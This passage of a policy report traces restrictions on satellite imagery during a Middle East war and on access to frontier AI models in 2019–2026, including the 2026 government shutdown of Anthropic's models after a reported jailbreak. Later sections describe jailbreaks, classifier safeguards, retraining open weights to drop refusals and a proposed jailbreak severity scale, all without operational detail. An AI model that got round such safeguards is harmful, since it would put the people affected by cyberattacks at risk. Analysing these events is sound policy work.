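3. On 13 July the Council, which represents the member governments, instructed the European Commission to hold back the data for 24 hours after the satellites collected it.

An ally's request therefore became a binding instruction within the EU. The Council's reason was that other countries or armed groups might use the data in ways that threatened European or allied interests. It did not claim that anyone had already done so.

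The delay applied to radar images from Sentinel-1, which can show ships, and to ordinary pictures from Sentinel-2. An annex gives the corners of the restricted area. By a rough calculation, the area covers about 100,000 square kilometres of open sea east of Oman, so the delay was probably meant to hide ships. A day's delay suits that purpose because a warship travelling at 20 knots can be almost 900 kilometres away by the time its picture is released.

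The mapping publication Geoawesome, in *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*, accepts that there was a security case for the delay but criticises its terms. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 data had usually appeared in under three hours, so companies had built services that depended on fast delivery. The decision had no end date or review date, and the Commission said only that the delay would last as long as necessary. Companies could not tell what would justify another restriction or how long it might last.

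The Council of the EU's *Coreper II, 22 July 2026* (2026) listed the decision's publication on the agenda for a meeting of EU ambassadors on 22 July. A week later, a one-sentence notice, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), declared the publication null and void without mentioning the delay itself. Under EU law, a decision addressed to a particular body generally takes effect when that body is notified, so the Commission may have kept applying it. The Council may simply not have wanted the coordinates made public.

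### The position in early December

On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits still affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that companies were restricting pictures of the Middle East at the government's request. By then the restrictions had lasted about nine months, with some easing in the summer and autumn. The companies still described them as voluntary or as their own policy.

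### Would Iran have used the pictures?

The government said it feared that Iran would use commercial pictures to aim at American forces. Planet gave the same reason in March, when it said it wanted to keep its pictures from being "tactically leveraged by adversarial actors". The concern is reasonable, because a daily picture of an air base can show where aircraft are parked, and a picture taken after an attack shows which missiles missed.

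But Iran had other sources. It had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, according to the Financial Times. Several news organisations reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting data and that China was supplying images. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for providing satellite images to Iran. In September SatNews reported in *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) that Russian images had helped Iran target American military sites.

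Foreign availability was again a problem, and a worse one than in most of the earlier cases, because Iran's suppliers wanted to help it. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US government's Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same areas. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company.

The restrictions may still have been useful. Planet photographs the same places more often than any other company, and Russia or China may not have given Iran everything it wanted. The companies' early cutoff may also have kept Iran from using American pictures. The case for a delay of a few days is therefore fairly strong.

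The case for withholding pictures indefinitely is much weaker. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR. This is truer of aircraft and ships, which move, than of buildings. A three-week-old picture might still help Iran decide which damaged radar to attack again. However, Iran had already published its own satellite pictures of more than a hundred strikes on bases and other sites, and the Washington Post found them genuine. Iran therefore seems to have had much of what it needed for fixed targets.

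Lair guessed that the real motive was embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed, such as the deaths of schoolgirls and American soldiers. Bill Greer, who once worked for Maxar and now runs a non-profit satellite project, also suspected that the administration was "restricting our own view of what's going on". The area covered by the limits gives both men some support. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that it included parts of Gaza and Lebanon where American forces are not officially stationed. Protecting American troops does not explain this well, though protecting Israeli troops might. Planet and Maxar had also limited pictures of Gaza in 2023, before the United States was at war, so embarrassment over an American war cannot explain those earlier limits.

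### What journalists and researchers lost

Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public evidence, said the blackout removed independent checks in the first one to three days after a strike, when governments are still arguing about what happened. Reporters could not get into Minab, and he thought the school strike might have remained "a contested claim rather than a documented event" without early pictures. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, was less worried by the two-week delay. He told GIJN that it mainly affected how certain his team could be, and how quickly.

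Journalists found substitutes, each with drawbacks:

- Airbus, a European company, sold sharp pictures for a few hundred dollars each. That is affordable for checking a known site but expensive for searching a country.
- Copernicus was free. Reuters used it to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal, and Bellingcat used its radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Its best ordinary pictures have a resolution of about 10 metres, enough to show that a district has changed but often not what kind of building stood there.
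- Iran's own pictures were sharp, but Iran chose which ones to publish.

The Washington Post combined several of these. Its reporters laid the Iranian pictures over older ones from Planet and coarser ones from Copernicus to check that they were real. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. They also used older Planet pictures to find ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown. The American restrictions left the reporters relying on Iranian pictures to check the US government's account of its losses.

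That investigation succeeded because Iran wanted people to know about the damage to American bases. Reporters investigating strikes on Iranian, Lebanese or Palestinian civilians may have no such source, and nobody can list the stories they have missed because of the restrictions. According to Abdel-Ghani, the restrictions make it harder to identify destroyed buildings and the weapons that hit them, to monitor Iran's nuclear programme, and to assess what refugees need.

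### Why companies comply without an order

The researcher Ollie Ballinger explained the companies' behaviour by saying, "The American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). Planet and Vantor both have extensive contracts with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Defence and intelligence is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, and expanded by more than 50 per cent in 2025.

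Planet also sells to newspapers, insurers, commodity traders and researchers. If it refused a government request, it could keep selling these customers pictures of one region for a few months, but it would risk future government contracts worth much more. It might lose those sales anyway, because the government could follow the request with an order under Planet's licence. In 2001 the government paid to keep pictures of Afghanistan off the market. By 2026 companies did enough business with the government that a request could have a similar effect.

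The companies say they restricted images for security reasons, not money, and they may mean it. Few executives would want their images used to kill soldiers, whoever their customers were. Planet began delaying images in March, a month before it told customers about a government request. Officials may have influenced the March delay too, since Planet had consulted some of them.

Two European examples give some support to Ballinger's explanation. Airbus, which depends less on the American government, sold images of Tehran to New Lines Magazine for an investigation of Israeli air strikes. American officials asked the EU to delay images of a patch of sea by only one day, much less than Planet says they asked of American companies. They may have expected the EU to refuse a larger request, though the EU's Copernicus images are also less useful for targeting.

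Congress may turn this informal influence into formal rules. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies, especially those with government contracts. The plan could make compliance a contract term, as the National Reconnaissance Office proposed in 2021. Greer's project, Common Space, is trying to avoid government influence by building a satellite for journalists and aid workers that does not depend on money from any government. It still has to raise money, guard against misuse, and find a country outside American control that will license the satellite.

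## 2019 to May 2026: AI companies begin to choose who may use their strongest models

Planet Labs withheld its pictures of the Middle East after the US government asked it to. AI companies began limiting access to their models in 2019 without any such request. At first, they delayed the full release of a text-writing program for a few months. By April 2026, only a short list of organisations could use a model skilled at finding ways to break into computers.

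An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company's control over its users therefore depends on whether it gives them that file.

### Three ways a model reaches its users

| Route | What the user gets | What the company can see | What the company can cut off |
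|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The whole model, to run on the user's own computers | At most, who downloaded it | Only future versions |
| Paid connection to a hosted model | Answers, sent to the customer's own software | The account, where requests come from, and usually what they contain | An account, a country, a type of request or the whole model |
| Consumer product | A website or app, such as ChatGPT | Each person's account and usually their conversations | The same, person by person |

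Downloadable weights are a shipped technology. Their owner can even retrain the model, for example so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

In the other two routes, the AI company runs the model itself and users send it requests. One is a paid connection that programmers call an API, short for application programming interface. Many customers use it to build the model into their own products, so the AI company sees the requests but may not know who typed them. The other is a consumer product, where the company deals with each person directly but may know little more than an email address and an approximate location, which the user can disguise.

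### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed. The company had trained four sizes and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. Its researchers wrote that they feared misuse of the larger ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. They hoped that "staggering releases" would give them time to study the risks of each size before publishing the next.

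OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, it let four research organisations study the full model, as its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes. These four organisations were an early, small version of the approved lists of 2026.

The partners' results were mixed. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last increase in size made little difference. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

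OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak evidence about the full model, because the public had not been able to use it. People could also have misused the smaller models without OpenAI noticing, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, after nine months of looking, OpenAI had not found the large amounts of fake text it had feared.

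Other researchers could also build their own version. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, though he later decided against it. The chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because other developers cooperated. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI also held back their larger models.

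By November others had released bigger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan mainly to give the field an example of a full staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the main purpose was to practise, because the field would need precedents for handling more dangerous research and somebody had to create them.

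### From published weights to hosted models

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. It offered access through an API from June 2020. It said the income would pay for research and that running the model itself would make it easier to respond to misuse. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has offered its Claude models without publishing their weights, and Google has done the same with Gemini. Meta and several Chinese companies continued to publish the weights of strong models.

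A company that hosts a model can block users who ask for help with a weapon, charge for every request, and keep rivals from examining the weights. Because hosting serves both safety and profit, the decision to host is weaker evidence of a company's motives than its choice of whom to exclude.

### Countries without service

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it offers its API and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the service elsewhere. The list includes Afghanistan but not China.

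For some time this rule had little effect. China's government blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still reach OpenAI's models through the API, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* explains. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed customers in unsupported countries to say that it had detected requests from their organisations in places it did not serve, and that it would start blocking such traffic on 9 July, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*. OpenAI could detect this from the requests it received, whereas a seller of supercomputers would have needed an inspector to learn as much about its customers.

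OpenAI gave no specific reason for the change. American export law did not require it, since using a program on an American server did not count as an export. The company may have wanted to avoid trouble with either government. It also had a commercial reason to keep Chinese AI companies from studying its models closely, but it lost customers as a result of the change. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese competitors, immediately invited OpenAI's developers to switch to their products.

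### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

A Chinese company can get around a limit based on location by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve, wherever that organisation operates. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes a description of the rule as the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed its own block the year before.

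Anthropic gave security as its reason. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in countries like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies find this hard to resist wherever they are based. Anthropic also said it wanted to keep an American adversary from advancing in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Pursuing that aim also hinders Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly since the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with an advanced model.

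The cost to Anthropic makes its security explanation more believable. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that hundreds of millions in revenue were at risk. The rule also covers Chinese-owned car makers and hotel chains, which don't compete with Anthropic and could only have brought it income. On the other hand, a reputation in Washington for strictness towards China may help a company that wants government contracts.

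The rule is harder to apply than a ban on countries, because a host can see where a request comes from but has to check company records to find out who owns the customer. The rule also does not exclude a firm that is 49 per cent Chinese-owned.

### Contracts against building rival models

In their terms of service, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also forbid customers from using the models' answers to develop competing models. They give no reason in the terms, but the worry is that a rival could collect many answers and train its own model to imitate them. The companies have since defended such bans partly on safety grounds, because an imitation may have the original's skills without its safeguards.

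The commercial motive is much plainer in this ban than in the limits on China. The ban applies equally to a rival start-up in California and a rival laboratory in Beijing, whatever their safeguards. If misuse were the only concern, the companies could exempt developers who met a safety standard. The ban is hard to enforce because the host can see what a customer asks but not what the customer later does with the answers.

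### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government first tried to control the models themselves in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned chips, but it also put some model weights on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cited chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as the reasons.

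The rule covered closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer had not published, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. By a rough calculation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need nine or ten months to do that much work at 40 per cent of their top speed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a guide by an American law firm, the control worked like this:

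1. Sending the weights abroad required a licence for every destination.
2. Officials would normally approve applications for 17 favoured places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, and for companies based there. They would normally refuse all others.
3. Companies based in the United States or the favoured places did not need a licence to move weights to their own secure facilities in most other countries. China and other countries under an American arms embargo were excluded.

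An American company could therefore have run its model in its own data centre in India, but officials would probably have stopped it from giving the weights to an Indian company.

The rule exempted published weights because American export rules do not cover published technology. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, which officials had to keep raising, this threshold would have risen automatically as foreign or domestic developers published better models.

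But the exemption also had the odd result that a company needed a licence to give its weights to one bank in Brazil, yet could post them online for the whole world, China included, without one. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text, shows that the officials intended this, since they wrote that the security guidelines for data centres do not "prevent intentional publication". The encryption rules of 1996 similarly exempted code in a printed book but not the same code on a disk. In practice, few companies would give away a model that was very expensive to train just to avoid needing a licence.

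The threshold shared another weakness with MTOPS. It counted the operations used to train a model, which are only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer with better methods could train a more dangerous model with fewer operations.

The rule also did not restrict hosted access. The same guidelines allowed approved data centres abroad to offer models through an API, and this would change only if the government restricted data centres in the United States in the same way. The rule therefore controlled a frontier model's weights but not its answers, and only the companies' own terms barred users in China from buying those answers.

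Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These objections fit the chip controls better than the control on model weights, which the announcement did not mention.

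The control on weights then stayed in the regulations for a year and a half. In May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce it. The department formally removed the control that November, Morrison Foerster reported.

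### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One weakness, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

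Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had similar models. It named 11 partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access because they built or maintained critical software, on which many other people depended. Anthropic did not publish a more exact test, and its announcement invited applications only from people who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.

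Partners shared up to $100 million of free use. After that, they paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

The selection fits the stated purpose fairly well. Google and Microsoft sell AI models in competition with Anthropic, and a company trying mainly to hide its product from rivals would have left them out. Repairs to Linux or a web browser protect even people who never had access to Mythos. But the list also had commercial advantages, because it introduced Anthropic's best model to some of the world's richest software buyers. All the named partners were American. A hospital in Spain would benefit when Microsoft fixed Windows, but it could not use Mythos to check software its own staff had written.

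Outsiders also had to trust much of what Anthropic said about the danger, because publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic described some flaws that developers had fixed. For others, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details, so that readers could later check that it had not changed its account.

The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then announced places for about 150 more organisations.

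### Daybreak

OpenAI responded on 11 May with Daybreak, which Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) presented as its answer to Anthropic. It built on an existing programme that reserved some models for selected organisations, Turner (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, reported. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists three levels:

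- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for general security work.
- GPT-5.5 with "Trusted Access for Cyber", for verified defenders who review code and test repairs.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more tightly restricted version for people who test a system by attacking it with permission.

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in both companies' programmes, which differed mainly in how others could join. On its website, OpenAI invited any company to request a scan of its software or contact the sales department, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted to work with "as many companies as possible now", according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils Daybreak, an AI-Powered Cybersecurity Project for Enterprise Software Defense*. A scan gave outside companies some of the benefit of the restricted model without access to it.

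The invitation still left the decision to OpenAI. Security firms that wanted to build Daybreak into their products filled in a form, and OpenAI contacted those whose work it considered "a good fit", which could have meant that they were trustworthy, good sales prospects or both. Anthropic took a similar step in October 2026, when it let security teams apply for three levels of access.

Both companies drew up their first lists themselves. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) noted that these lists often included major business customers. American export controls had not previously restricted access to Anthropic's models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), but they began to in June.

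## June to December 2026: governments step into decisions on AI model access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to share some of those decisions with the government. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary used export law to bar every foreigner from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone.

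### Executive Order 14409

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and cyberdefence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model".
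3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have a model before the public does. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

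Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The first partners Anthropic named in April were mostly large technology companies.

Participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department kept its power to require export licences.

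The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review misses any developer that declines to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal computers holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they differ in their safeguards, mainly in classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards because its users are supposed to be defenders who need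 its full capabilities.

A classifier can't reliably tell an attacker from a defender, since both may ask where a program's weaknesses are. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin annoyed programmers, but it meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material.

Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. Before Fable's release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned that somebody probably would eventually.

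### The shutdown of 12 June

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat without giving details.

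In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

This was an is-informed letter, the private notice that the department normally uses for narrower purposes. Just Security gives the example of letters requiring American chip companies to get a licence to supply particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

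Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable, including American customers, to whom the order did not apply. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Because Anthropic provided Fable as a service, it could withdraw it within five hours of the letter.

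### How access returned

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

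Fable remained unavailable for another few days, so the version with fewer safeguards came back into use first. This makes some sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted Anthropic's classifiers, since anyone with an account could use Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both versions, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, lists the commitments in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for notice or appeal.

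Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the classifier made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The administration explained itself mainly through social media and anonymous interviews. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, complained that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could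 have avoided the order by pausing access.

An administration official gave Axios a broader reason, saying that Mythos had set a new bar and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. By this account, the government wanted time to prepare more than it wanted one classifier repaired.

According to Semafor, officials also thought that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company without being threatened with export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might have tried to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

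Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It tested other models on the same material, and GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

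Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said practically nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). More than 80 security executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

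The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether Amazon had unlocked anything unusual, but much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests, and Moussouris got the report from the company. Officials may also have known things they have not disclosed. A government could reasonably worry that a company quick to dismiss a minor jailbreak might also dismiss a serious one.

Concern about foreign partners better explains why the order covered Mythos. The jailbreak does not explain it, because Mythos already had fewer safeguards than Fable, so a way round Fable's safeguards made Mythos no more dangerous. Neither reason explains why a Canadian needed a licence and an American did not, since an American can jailbreak a model just as easily. Officials most likely wanted the models off the market, as the 1 p.m. call suggests, and used export law because it was the quickest power they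 had, even though it applies only to foreigners.

Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by hostility towards Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply chain risk in February. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. Hostility is a less convincing main motive because the administration also restricted OpenAI's newest model two weeks later, although it did so through a request rather than an order.

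### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale with four criteria:

- Capability gain: how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than tools that anyone can already get.
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
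- Discoverability: how easily other people could find or learn the technique.

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on capability gain and fairly low on breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, because asking a model to fix flaws takes no special skill. The two sides could not have settled their argument in June with this scale unless they had agreed on how to weigh the scores. But they could have used it to see that they disagreed mostly about whether other models could do the same.

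### The legal grounds and the Legion suit

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the order's two legal grounds in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

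The main objection is that using a model remotely had never counted as an export. BIS had taken this view in its advisory opinions on hosted software, which were still on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that authority. The advisory opinions are better evidence, because lawmakers sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

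It was also unclear what the government was controlling. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had avoided this problem by listing model weights.

Lutnick also required a licence for the whole world, although the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' skill at hacking gives the government some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government's best argument is probably that an item can reach China through a third country. That would justify checks on foreign customers more easily than a ban on Anthropic's employees in California.

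In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires for controls on emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested rival models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company had built its platform on Fable and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

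Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court therefore decided whether giving a foreigner a model's answers counts as an export. The Bernstein encryption case had also ended without a lasting ruling after the government changed its rules.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of who chose its users

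OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The limit covered all three versions, including Luna, the cheap, fast one. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to have the government approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become permanent, but called cooperation the quickest route to a general release.

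The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light". The public release followed on 9 July.

A White House official disputed this description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI had written that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios and other outlets reported that the government had approved the partners.

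The denial is legally accurate, since OpenAI received a request and could have refused it. But OpenAI's choice was hardly free, because the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline two weeks earlier and Lutnick could have sent OpenAI a similar letter. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". The denial also doesn't match Anthropic's situation in late June, when Lutnick's own letter listed who could have Mythos without a licence.

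Critics called the result licensing in practice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight. An article in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of prior approval. But GPT-5.6 reached the public only 13 days after the first companies received it, and the extra tests may have been worth that delay. The stronger complaint is that nobody outside the talks knew how the government had chosen the 20 companies, or what would have made it refuse one.

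### The unpublished framework

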